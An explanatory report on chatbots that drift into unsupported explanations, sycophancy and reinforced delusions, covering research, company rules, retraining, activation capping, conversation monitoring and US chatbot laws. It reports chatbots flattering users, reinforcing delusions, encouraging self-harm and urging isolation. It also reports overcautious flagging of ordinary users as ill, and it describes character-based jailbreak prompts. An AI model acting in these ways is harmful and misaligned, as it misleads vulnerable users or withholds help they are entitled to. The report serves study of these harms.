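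Loss of sleep came up in 15.7% of accounts and social isolation in 56.8%, but neither figure shows what came first. Lost sleep can trigger mania and is also a symptom of it, and talking to a chatbot late into the night also reduces sleep. The researchers recorded isolation as an outcome, but companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, so many people may have been lonely to begin with. The reports also lack a comparison group of unharmed users, and Morrin and colleagues warn against using them to estimate risk or infer causation.

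### Do chatbots cause delusions, worsen them or accompany them?

Delusions have long featured the technology of their time. Nielsen and Osler cite James Tilly Matthews, who, according to an account from 1810, believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. The loom did not cause his illness, and on this view, conversations with a chatbot don't contribute to psychosis either. The transcripts only record delusions about chatbots in people who would have become psychotic anyway.

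Nielsen and Osler think chatbots are more likely to aggravate existing vulnerabilities than to produce psychosis by themselves. One of their arguments is that so many people use chatbots that, if chatbots could induce psychosis, there should have been far more cases. This argument rules out a large effect but not a small one. At a typical estimate of 25 new cases per 100,000 people each year, 225,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would develop psychosis annually even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the rate by 5%, there would be about 11,000 additional cases a year, and nobody could distinguish them from the rest without careful records.

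The case of Eugene Torres, an accountant whom Chandra and colleagues describe, shows how hard it is to tell what causes such beliefs. He had no history of mental illness and began by using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed that he was living in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he cut ties with his family and took more ketamine. The chatbot clearly made things worse, but it is less clear whether it started the belief, since ketamine can itself produce a sense of unreality.

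Mehta and colleagues used the Stanford chat logs to test whether the chatbot merely accompanies the user's beliefs or also influences them. They compared a statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other with one in which the chatbot has no influence on the user, and the two-way model fitted the logs significantly better. A delusional message from a user had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's replies. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but took longer to fade by half (0.81 turns against 0.46).

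This is evidence, but not proof, that chatbots do more than accompany delusions. A worsening illness could make a user write messages that elicit delusional replies, and could also make the user's next messages more delusional regardless of what the chatbot said. Another weakness is that the model that labeled each message also read the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made an ambiguous answer from the user look delusional too. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment could settle the question, and that trying to induce delusions in people would be unethical.

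The evidence so far best supports the middle position, that chatbots can strengthen and prolong some delusions. It is not yet clear whether they can also cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

### Existential drift

Nielsen and Osler argue that the arithmetic, the MIT model and the chat-log study miss a wider change by treating the problem as one of false belief. They call this change existential drift. Their argument starts from an idea in phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies the structure of experience. The idea is that things already appear to people as familiar, important or strange, rather than as parts of a neutral world that people then form beliefs about. Other people help to keep that sense of reality stable, because they see the same things from a different position and sometimes object.

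A chatbot seems to offer such a second perspective, but it has no independent view of the user's life and mostly builds on what the user has told it. If it becomes someone's main companion, its agreement can make an increasingly private way of seeing things feel normal. The user may sense a growing gap between the world they share with the chatbot and everyone else's, or they may not notice it because the chatbot's company hides how isolated they have become. Although there is no group involved, Nielsen and Osler compare this to joining a cult or a conspiracy group.

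In the constructed conversation, the user might sincerely say they don't believe in a calling but still begin to experience every missed call and rainy evening as significant. Asking about their beliefs would not reveal this. Existential drift need not amount to psychosis. Nielsen and Osler call their account of how it happens speculative. They offer no measurements, and it isn't obvious what would count as evidence against it.

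### Measuring what happens to the user

Much of this uncertainty exists because researchers have studied transcripts more than people. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin and colleagues propose measuring people directly after short conversations. They would record people's certainty, openness to counterevidence and urge to continue, as well as how agitated they feel, how they sleep that night and what they do afterward. People who are more certain aren't always less open. Someone might be 80% sure that a parent envied them and still be glad to hear a sibling's version, while someone else is only 60% sure but refuses to discuss it.

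They also propose supervised, low-risk experiments that compare chatbot settings, such as different levels of sycophancy, to test whether a chatbot changes people's certainty. They suggest a clinical register too, in which patients could donate transcripts and let researchers link them to health records. The register could show whether changes in certainty precede illness.

The same measurements could test whether people become more certain because they miscount evidence. Researchers could have a chatbot agree with a mild, harmless theory five times and ask participants how certain they are after each reply. If their certainty rose just as much after they had learned that the chatbot agrees with everyone, mistakenly assuming that it is impartial could not be the whole reason for the rise.

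## What should a chatbot say instead, and can it be trained to?

A chatbot that doesn't know why someone cancels plans still has to reply when the user keeps asking why. Before developers can train it to give a better reply, they have to decide what a better reply would be, and there are at least three views on that. One is that the chatbot should give only reflective responses and well-established evidence. Another is that it may offer several explanations, as long as it marks them as guesses. A third is that it may answer within a religious or symbolic framework the user already holds, such as a faith or astrology.

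### Three better replies

In the last turn of the constructed conversation, the chatbot calls the user's sensitivity a gift and the cancellations preparation for a calling. By then its earlier replies have filled the context with invented causes, so a better reply should first take them back. It might begin: "I've been presenting guesses as facts. You've told me that you cancel on the day, feel relieved and then feel guilty. Nothing you've said points to a disorder, a buried memory or an envious parent." The three views lead to different continuations:

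- Reflection and established evidence: "I don't know why this started. Relief tends to make people avoid the same thing again, so it may be part of what keeps this going. What was the hour before the last cancellation like?"
- Several guesses: "You might be tired by evening, find groups hard work, or be saying yes to plans you never wanted. If it's tiredness, you'd probably keep a lunch date. If it's groups, you'd keep plans with one friend. I can't tell which it is, and it may be none of them."
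- The user's own framework, supposing they had asked about drawing the Hermit in a tarot reading: "In tarot, the Hermit usually stands for solitude and looking inward, so a reader might ask what you get from the time alone. The card can't tell us why you cancel, though."

Reflection is the safest choice for the rest of the conversation because restating what the user said adds no new claim for the chatbot to build on or save to memory for later chats. The drawback is that the user doesn't get an answer, which matters most to people who have nobody else to ask. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that some people told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Only 22% of people mentioned looking for support elsewhere, although others may have done so without mentioning it.

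Offering several guesses answers the question and shows the user that rival explanations fit the same facts. The drawback is that the hedges get lost. In the constructed conversation, the chatbot introduced a guess with "perhaps" and stated it as fact within one or two turns, and a memory system that condenses conversations may keep the guess but drop the "maybe". A list can also look more complete than it is. If each of three listed causes has a 20% chance of being the main one, there is a 40% chance that the main cause isn't on the list.

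Answering within a framework respects a choice the user has made. Someone who asks what their faith teaches about guilt wants an answer to that question, not a lecture on avoidance. Problems start when the user's questions shift from the framework to the world. A chatbot can answer "What does the Hermit stand for?" from any tarot handbook, but "Does the card mean my sister resents me?" is about a real person, and the card provides no information about her.

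The three views suit different requests, so they conflict less than they seem to. When a user only repeats "but why?", it seems best for the chatbot to offer a short list of guesses once, with a way to tell them apart. It should then suggest no more causes until the user gives new facts. This is a judgment, since no experiment appears to have tested the three replies against each other on users in that position.

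### What the companies' rules allow

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and Anthropic uses its own in training. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, ask Claude to be calibrated, expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has. That rules out stating the fear as a fact, as in turn 4. They are just as critical of deliberately vague answers meant to placate people or avoid controversy, which they call "epistemic cowardice". A chatbot that had good reason to suspect a cause but only paraphrased the user to avoid saying so would break this rule, so the constitution doesn't support using reflection in every case.

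In one of their examples, a person whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't simply claim that nothing could have been done. It can point out that hindsight gives a clarity the owner didn't have at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared. A chatbot can therefore choose what to emphasize out of kindness, as long as it doesn't leave the person with a false belief.

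Askell and Carlsmith also defend answering questions within a framework. If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. They don't regard this as deception, because the context makes clear that the answer assumes the framework, and the user can still ask Claude what it thinks of tarot's predictive power. They want Claude to take more care where a framework could do harm, as with alternative medicine.

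The calling in turn 8 fails this test because the user had brought no spiritual framework for the chatbot to answer within. Micky Small's conversations with ChatGPT would also fail it because, by her account, the chatbot kept answering as if the story were real when she repeatedly asked whether it was.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains approved sample replies that fit more than one of the three views. When a user who gets dizzy when standing up asks what is wrong, the approved reply describes a typical cause, mentions several others and suggests when to see a doctor. "You have orthostatic hypotension" counts as a violation, although it may well be true. When a user asks whether to break up with someone, the approved reply is closer to reflection. It leaves the decision to the user and asks what was happening when their feelings began to change.

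For conversations about mental health, OpenAI tells the model not to diagnose the user or pretend to know what they are going through. When discussing frameworks, the model may explain that no factual evidence supports a practice, but it shouldn't condemn the practice entirely or try to persuade the user to give it up.

The samples also show how hard it is to word such replies. In one, a user says that newscasters on television can read their thoughts. The approved reply sensibly asks about times when the user was thinking something and the newscasters mentioned nothing related, which could count against the belief. But it opens with "it really seems like you've noticed a strong link", which a deluded person might take as agreement. In a second version, the user is distressed and wants to know why the newscasters are targeting them. The approved reply says that some people notice such symptoms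 when under stress. It therefore offers a cause too, but hedges it and goes on to suggest talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts.

OpenAI gives its rules different levels of authority. The rule against encouraging delusions is at the highest level, which neither users nor developers can override. The rule against sycophancy is at the second-lowest level, and the one on expressing uncertainty is at the lowest. Protection is therefore stronger for severe cases than for ordinary ones, such as a confident theory about someone's attachment style. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. But a premise is usually something the user's question takes for granted, and in the constructed conversation the unsupported claims came from the chatbot.

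The rule on uncertainty includes a ranking. From best to worst, the outcomes are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI attaches no numbers to them, but invented ones show what such a ranking could mean in practice. Suppose the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4, and an explanation has probability p of being right:

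average score of a hedged answer = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

average score of a confident answer = 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4

With these scores, the model should decline to name a cause when p is below 50%, hedge between 50% and 75%, and sound confident only above 75%. If ten causes of the cancelled plans are equally likely, each has at most a 10% chance of being right, so the chatbot shouldn't name one even with a hedge. A short list could reach 50% if a few causes are much more common than the rest and the scoring counts a list as right whenever it includes the true cause.

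Both documents set targets. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the rules as a framework for how models should behave and doesn't claim that they already do. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of its constitution.

### Retraining Claude on relationship conversations

The most relevant attempt to train better replies came from Anthropic's study of personal guidance, which found sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations. Anthropic identified the ways users had pushed back before Claude gave in, and built artificial relationship scenarios from them. In training, Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded both on how well they followed Claude's constitution. Anthropic used this data to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

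Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave each new model part of a conversation as if the model had written the earlier replies itself, then graded what the model wrote next. Anthropic compares this to steering a ship that is already moving, because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. The method is well suited to studying drift because it measures whether a model can recover after the earlier replies have gone wrong.

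Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, when giving relationship guidance. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also improved across personal guidance as a whole. In the conversation about whether text messages were clingy, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had changed its answer under pressure, Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout. It based this answer on something the user had said. When another user asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on their writing, Mythos Preview declined because it didn't have enough information. A chatbot should say something very similar about the cancelled plans.

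The cause of the improvement is uncertain because many things change between one model and the next. Anthropic points out that it has no comparison that would isolate the effect of the new data. That would require a second version of Opus 4.7, trained in the same way but without the relationship scenarios. Training on these scenarios may also explain the gains in other domains, such as careers and health, but so might some other change in the new models that reduced sycophancy everywhere. A harder test of whether the training carries over would use a kind of pressure that the scenarios may not have contained, such as a user who states no opinion and only asks "but why?".

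The size of the improvement may also depend on the test. Anthropic chose conversations in which earlier models had failed, and these are likely to be harder for those models than for a new one. Copies of Claude graded the responses in both the training and the test, so the new models may partly have learned to produce what a Claude grader scores highly. The result also does not mean that sycophancy has fallen from 25% to 12.5% in everyday relationship conversations, because the 25% came from ordinary use and the test was deliberately difficult.

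### Keeping a model close to its usual persona

Lu and colleagues, who identified the Assistant Axis, tried a method that changes the model's activations while it writes and needs no further training. Their method is called activation capping, and it stops the activations from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, or stage of processing, in the network. The vector v is the direction of the axis, scaled to a length of 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it. The threshold τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above the threshold, the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to the threshold. With a threshold of 5, a position of 3 becomes 5 and a position of 7 stays the same.

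The researchers set the threshold close to the average position of a model's normal replies as an assistant. They applied the cap at 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the models with 1,100 prompts designed to obtain harmful answers by assigning the model a character willing to give them. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence.

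That 60% is a relative reduction. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the setting because it performed well on these measures, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

The evidence for distressed and deluded users consists of three case studies. With capping, Qwen stopped encouraging a user who believed they were uncovering an AI's consciousness, and nudged them toward healthier behavior. It still supported an isolated user it had promised to stay with forever, but suggested contact with other people. Without capping, Llama approved when a distressed user talked of leaving the world behind. With capping, it recognized the signs of serious distress.

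Lu and colleagues replayed each conversation with the same user messages. This makes the replies easy to compare, but it doesn't show how a user would react to the better ones. Three selected conversations also aren't enough to estimate how often capping helps. The models were smaller than those in the leading chatbots and didn't reason step by step before replying.

Capping would probably do little about much of the ordinary drift, because it guards against a change of character, and an overconfident assistant can make the diagnosis in turn 5 without one. Roles such as consultant are near the assistant end of the axis, and a chatbot can attribute cancelled plans to "an avoidant attachment style" in a professional voice.

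A change in what the user asks can also return a model to its usual assistant behavior. In a fourth case study, Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a broker who helped with insider trading. After the user asked a series of practical questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, Qwen's activations returned to the assistant's normal range, even without capping. When the user next asked about a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests. Practical questions might have a similar effect on a chatbot that has begun to talk about callings, though the researchers didn't test this.

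### Reminders during the conversation

Another option is to add instructions partway through a conversation, as Anthropic has done in its own product. In its published 2025 system prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic told the model that it might forget its instructions in long conversations, so reminders might appear at the end of a user's message.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared the timing and content of such reminders. In 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD who told a friend about their school day. Model graders rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54 after every four messages. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 as the models lost the character. The table shows how much each kind of reminder slowed the decline.

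| Text added to the conversation | When it was added | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Full description of the character | At fixed points | 35% |
| Full description of the character | When the score had drifted | 38% |
| Two-sentence reminder | At fixed points | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | When the score had drifted | 27% |
| Instruction about the specific behavior that had drifted | When the score had drifted | 87% |

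Sending reminders only after signs of drift had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, perhaps because a model has to go wrong before it gets one. The content of the reminders made a larger difference than their timing. The specific instructions came from a separate model, which read the last four messages and told the student which symptoms to show more or less of. But this model was also given the graders' ratings for each symptom, which showed exactly which items would raise the score. Even with this help, the average score fell from 26.6 to 18.9.

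This is only an analogy for conversations about personal problems. The models in the study were losing an assigned character, whereas a drifting chatbot may keep its default persona but claim too much. Still, the comparison suggests that a general reminder not to diagnose would help less than a note about the particular mistake, such as "You have treated a fear of judgment as established, but the user never mentioned one." A second model could write such notes if it could reliably separate what the user reported from what the chatbot added. No published study appears to have tested this.

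### OpenAI's figures and the tests for new models

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that replies falling short of the company's standards dropped by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and 80% for emotional reliance on AI. The company estimated these figures by counting replies in recent ChatGPT conversations that didn't fully comply with guidelines it had drawn up with the experts.

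OpenAI's two other measurements gave quite different results for psychosis, mania and similar emergencies. Clinicians who judged replies in difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesired ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, compliance rose from 27% for the previous GPT-5 to 92% for the updated one, so failures fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. The comparisons use different conversations and different older models, so their results needn't agree, but the clinicians found the smallest reduction.

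These figures count departures from OpenAI's own guidelines and don't measure whether users were better off. They also leave out most ordinary drift, such as a reply that calls someone's partner a narcissist, because it involves no psychosis, suicide risk or reliance on AI. Ordinary flattery isn't counted either, and Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 flattered its simulated users more often than it pushed back.

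Companies have since begun using such measurements to test new models. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future releases. Anthropic now tracks in its system cards how well Claude follows the principles of honesty and user autonomy in its constitution. These principles are more relevant to unsupported explanations than sycophancy is.

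However, short tests can miss drift. In March 2026, OpenAI's alignment blog described a set of tests for the Model Spec. Each test is a short conversation that targets one clause, and a model grades the reply against a brief description of compliance. A model could pass a test like this on diagnoses and still diagnose the user at turn 5 of a real conversation. Developers could reduce this risk by starting some tests in the middle of a conversation that has already gone wrong, as Anthropic did.

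It seems possible to build chatbots that resist this drift, because some models already do. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* argues that developers of future systems should now have to do at least as well as the safer models in its comparison.

### When the correction goes too far

A chatbot can become colder without becoming more accurate. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold and asked for the old one back. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and soon made GPT-5 warmer.

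OpenAI has kept adjusting the tone since then. In January 2026, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. In February, it made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone" and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In March, it released a version of GPT-5.3 Instant with fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends.

These complaints are weak evidence about the quality of explanations. A user may find a model cold because it is curt or because it has stopped agreeing with them. Tone also doesn't show whether an explanation is supported, since "This is social anxiety" is both cold and unsupported, and a list of guesses can be friendly. Generic disclaimers add little, but removing caveats is especially risky for personal questions, where "perhaps" may be the only word that marks a claim about someone's childhood as a guess.

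A more serious overcorrection is to treat ordinary beliefs as signs of illness. In 2025, Anthropic instructed Claude to watch for signs of mania, psychosis or detachment from reality. Some users then complained that it questioned their mental health during ordinary creative or philosophical conversations. Suggesting that a user is ill can itself be an unsupported explanation. For example, many bereaved people sense the presence of the person who has died, and a chatbot that calls this a symptom does so without good evidence.

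Some false alarms are unavoidable because psychosis and mania are rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of either. Suppose a model flags 90% of these people and 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would flag about six people with such signs and about 100 without them, so roughly 94% of its warnings would be false alarms. A gentle question about sleep would do most of those 100 people no harm, but suggesting that they might be psychotic could harm them.

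Automatic referrals to a professional can have another drawback. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. They worry that training Claude to follow this rule even when it doesn't serve the person could change how Claude sees its role in general, teaching it to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs.

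A chatbot can avoid some of this by responding to what the user has reported and leaving the belief alone. A sample in the *Model Spec* does this well. A user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to "universal truths" and wants to fly to Iceland the next day. The approved reply mentions the lack of sleep and the impulsive decision, and suggests talking to a professional or someone the user trusts, without disputing the universal truths. Developers could test for overcorrection by having a well-rested user say the same words about universal truths while planning a vacation for next summer. If the model still recommended a professional, it would be reacting to the belief.

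## What can product design, law and users do?

Retraining a model is up to its developer. A company can also change the product around the model, for example by interrupting long sessions or letting users delete what the chatbot remembers. Lawmakers have begun to require some of these changes, mostly for children. Users can partly protect themselves, though those who most need to step back from a conversation may be the least likely to notice that they need to.

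### Breaks and time limits

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, requires companies to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, according to *SB 1119* (2026), the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the follow-up bill. At two minutes per exchange, three hours is 90 exchanges, and the constructed conversation about cancelled plans would have reached the spiritual calling after 16 minutes, before the first required reminder.

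Reminders suit the severe cases better. Micky Small, who spent more than ten hours a day with ChatGPT, would have seen about three daily. A break gives the user a chance to sleep or talk to someone, but when they return to the same conversation, the invented causes are still in the chatbot's context.

A time limit is stricter. In a June 2026 draft of California's second chatbot law, the default limit for children was one hour per conversation and two hours per day. The evidence for limiting length comes from tests of models. Based on *DelusionEval*, cutting a history from 400 messages to 100 might make delusional replies about 12 percentage points less common. But models can still produce such replies with a short history if the conversation has already gone wrong.

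A time limit doesn't stop a conversation from growing long, because the user can reopen it the next day. A limit may also cut off someone in distress at two in the morning, when nobody else is awake. Researchers could test whether limits help by assigning them to randomly chosen users, then comparing users with and without limits on how confident they become in the chatbot's explanations and how well they sleep.

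### Memory that users can inspect or switch off

Switching off a chatbot's memory stops a theory from carrying over into new chats. Jain and colleagues tested something close to this and found that a stored profile of the user made three of five models more sycophantic. But without memory, the chatbot also loses useful information, such as a past manic episode or the fact that an earlier theory turned out to be wrong.

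Letting users inspect the memory is probably a weaker safeguard. Someone who has accepted that they have an avoidant attachment style will leave a note about it in place. Recording where each claim came from might help, for example "The chatbot suggested an avoidant attachment style. The user had reported only cancelled plans." Researchers would need to test whether users and models then treat the claim as a guess.

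### Watching the whole conversation

A filter that checks one message at a time will miss much of the drift. "This is social anxiety" is reasonable in some conversations, and detecting that it has no basis in this one requires comparing it with what the user has reported. The tool that Moore and colleagues built for the Stanford chat logs processes each message together with the three before it. At turn 8 of the constructed conversation, that context would include two "but why?" messages and the reply about the envious parent, but not the facts about the cancelled plans.

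False alarms also become more likely as a conversation gets longer. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1.4% over 14 messages, the median length in the Stanford logs. It is 39% over 500 messages and more than 99% over 5,067, the length of the longest conversation in those logs. A company that acted on any single flag would interrupt most of its heaviest users, whether or not anything was wrong.

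The model made mistakes even in logs from people in serious trouble. It flagged 81 user messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and the researchers confirmed 69 of them (85%). Of the 133 it flagged for violent thoughts, they confirmed 82 (62%). In ordinary chats, where such messages are rarer, a larger share of flagged messages would probably be false positives. A detector can also miss people who use euphemisms.

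Role-play is especially difficult for detectors, because "I am the last prophet" could be a line from a novel. Moore and colleagues revised their tool many times to separate role-play from sincere statements. One of their participants began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Labeling this conversation as fiction would have been accurate only at the start. The researchers recommend using their tool only for broad statistics, or as a filter before people read the messages.

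Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. If staff review flagged chats, strangers will read about users' marriages, faith and traumas. Anonymity is part of what draws people to chatbots, so users who know that someone may be reading might say less or move to a product with fewer safeguards. For ordinary drift, a second model could send the chatbot corrections without alerting anyone. A false alarm would then do little more than make the chatbot ask the user an unnecessary question.

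Privacy rules can limit monitoring. The June draft of California's second law described an "ephemeral mode" that deletes a conversation within 48 hours. Once the conversation was deleted, the company couldn't trace how a theory had developed over several weeks.

### Handing the conversation over

A company that detects a problem can pass the conversation to another model. *DelusionEval* in effect tested this by having new models take over conversations that other chatbots had spoiled. GPT-5.4 did much better than Grok 4.20, so the benefit depends on which model takes over. The new model might do better still if it received only the user's messages. In the constructed conversation, it would then read one account of the cancelled plans and seven repetitions of "but why?", with none of the invented causes.

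These tests can't show how users react when a chatbot's way of talking suddenly changes. Participants in the Stanford study invented rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next, and worried that someone would erase it. A person that attached may try to get the old character back.

The usual safeguard in a crisis is to refer the user to outside help. When users in the Stanford logs expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside resources in only 56.4% of cases, and in 9.9% they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Many participants had repeated crises while chatting, so Moore and colleagues suggest that giving out a crisis line number may not work for everyone. They propose instead that crisis responders review flagged chats and join the conversation directly. This wouldn't depend on the user making a call, but it is the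 most intrusive option.

When a user has a mistaken theory about cancelled dinners, the chatbot could suggest talking to someone who knows some of the facts, such as the friend who was left waiting or a sibling who grew up in the same house. A crisis line would not help with this kind of problem.

### Which laws reach unsupported explanations?

US states have been especially active. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. The table shows how directly some of the main measures address the problem.

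| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it protects | Closest it comes to unsupported explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors | Disclosure that the chatbot is an AI |
| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Main duties begin in July 2027 | Children, or everyone if the company doesn't determine ages | Excessive flattery, reliance and isolation |
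| New York, S-3008C | In force since November 2025 | All users | Reminders that the chatbot isn't human |
| New York, S9051B | Takes effect in January 2027 | Minors and users of unchecked age | Flattery, claims of emotion, secrecy |
| Illinois, HB 1806 | In force since August 2025 | Everyone | AI that provides therapy |
| Letter from 42 attorneys general | Sent in December 2025, not binding | All users | "Sycophantic and delusional outputs" |
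| Eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI | Filed in October 2026 | Consumers in those states | Alleged reinforcement of delusions |

#### California and New York

SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The newer law keeps this definition, which probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, according to *Adam's Law*, a law firm's summary (Eichen and Leong, 2026). Companies must have a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. But these rules don't prohibit a chatbot from telling an adult that their mother envied them.

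The second law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It replaces SB 243's rules for minors, including the three-hour reminder, and requires companies to turn off memory between conversations by default for children. According to *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release from the bill's authors, only a parent can change such settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery" and emotionally manipulative replies that foster reliance or isolation.

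A ban on flattery would cover the special gift in turn 8 of the constructed conversation but not the buried memory in turn 6, because that isn't flattery. The June draft would also have required companies to stop chatbots from trying to diagnose children, with some exceptions, which would have covered turn 5. The press release on the final bill doesn't mention diagnosis, although its list of harmful replies is not complete.

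New York's older law, S-3008C, requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind people regularly that they aren't talking to a human. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a new law, S9051B, on October 28, 2026. It bans twelve categories of unsafe features, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog post based on the bill text, the law covers more than products sold as companions. Its definition of unsafe features also applies "at any point in a conversation". This matters for drift because a chatbot that behaves well only in its first few replies would not comply.

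Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the bans cover flattery and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behavior begins.

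Neither new law does much for adults once a company has confirmed their age. Yet Small was in her fifties, and the four participants in the Stanford study who gave their details were between 30 and 55.

#### Illinois and Europe

Illinois law bars AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions for users of any age, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. A product sold as an AI therapist would break this law if it diagnosed users, but a general-purpose chatbot that offered the same diagnosis in passing probably would not, because it isn't presented as therapy. The law also exempts religious counseling, so it is poorly suited to limiting spiritual explanations.

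The European Union's AI Act protects adults by banning AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that drifts because of its training and context may not count as purposefully manipulative, and most mistaken theories about a marriage won't cause significant harm. Britain's Online Safety Act is no better suited to the problem, because it deals mainly with illegal content and content harmful to children.

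#### The attorneys general and the courts

The letter from the 42 attorneys general comes closest to describing the drift. They told chatbot developers to "mitigate the harm caused by sycophantic and delusional outputs", and called such outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that undermine people's ability to make their own choices. The letter isn't limited to minors or to self-harm. But it creates no new legal duties, and an explanation can be unsupported without being sycophantic or delusional.

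In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven private lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. Florida sued in June 2026 and British Columbia in September, and there are now dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer.

On October 14, 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, that the chatbot can reinforce delusional thinking, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states are seeking court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages. OpenAI replied that it already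 has parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Most of these safeguards do little for the adults whom the states say the company misled.

The states are relying on consumer protection law, so much depends on what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT's safety. Even if they win, the courts may never have to decide whether a particular explanation had enough support. A regulator would find it difficult to judge this, since it would have to weigh the evidence behind each claim about a stranger's childhood. A more practical rule would require companies to test their chatbots in long conversations and show the results to an auditor. Adam's Law already requires risk assessments and independent audits, though only for companies that let children use their chatbots.

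### Sentience, affection and data about harm

Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not claim to be sentient or express romantic or platonic interest in users. In the logs, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

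These are correlations, so a ban might not shorten the conversations. People who are already attached may both talk longer and prompt more affection from the chatbot. The researchers accept that such replies can be harmless in fiction, but point to the participant who came to believe their own fiction. A strict rule against platonic interest would also forbid fairly mild warmth, such as "I'm proud to have walked this with you." The rule would do little about ordinary drift, because a chatbot can diagnose someone without claiming to feel anything.

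Their recommendation on data would help more widely. They ask companies to share anonymized records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories, and to include borderline cases with no reported harm. Researchers could then compare harmed users with similar users who were not harmed, which the Stanford logs don't allow. Borderline cases matter most for ordinary drift, because few people would report a confident theory about their attachment style as harm. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, but those reports cover suicide, not false explanations.

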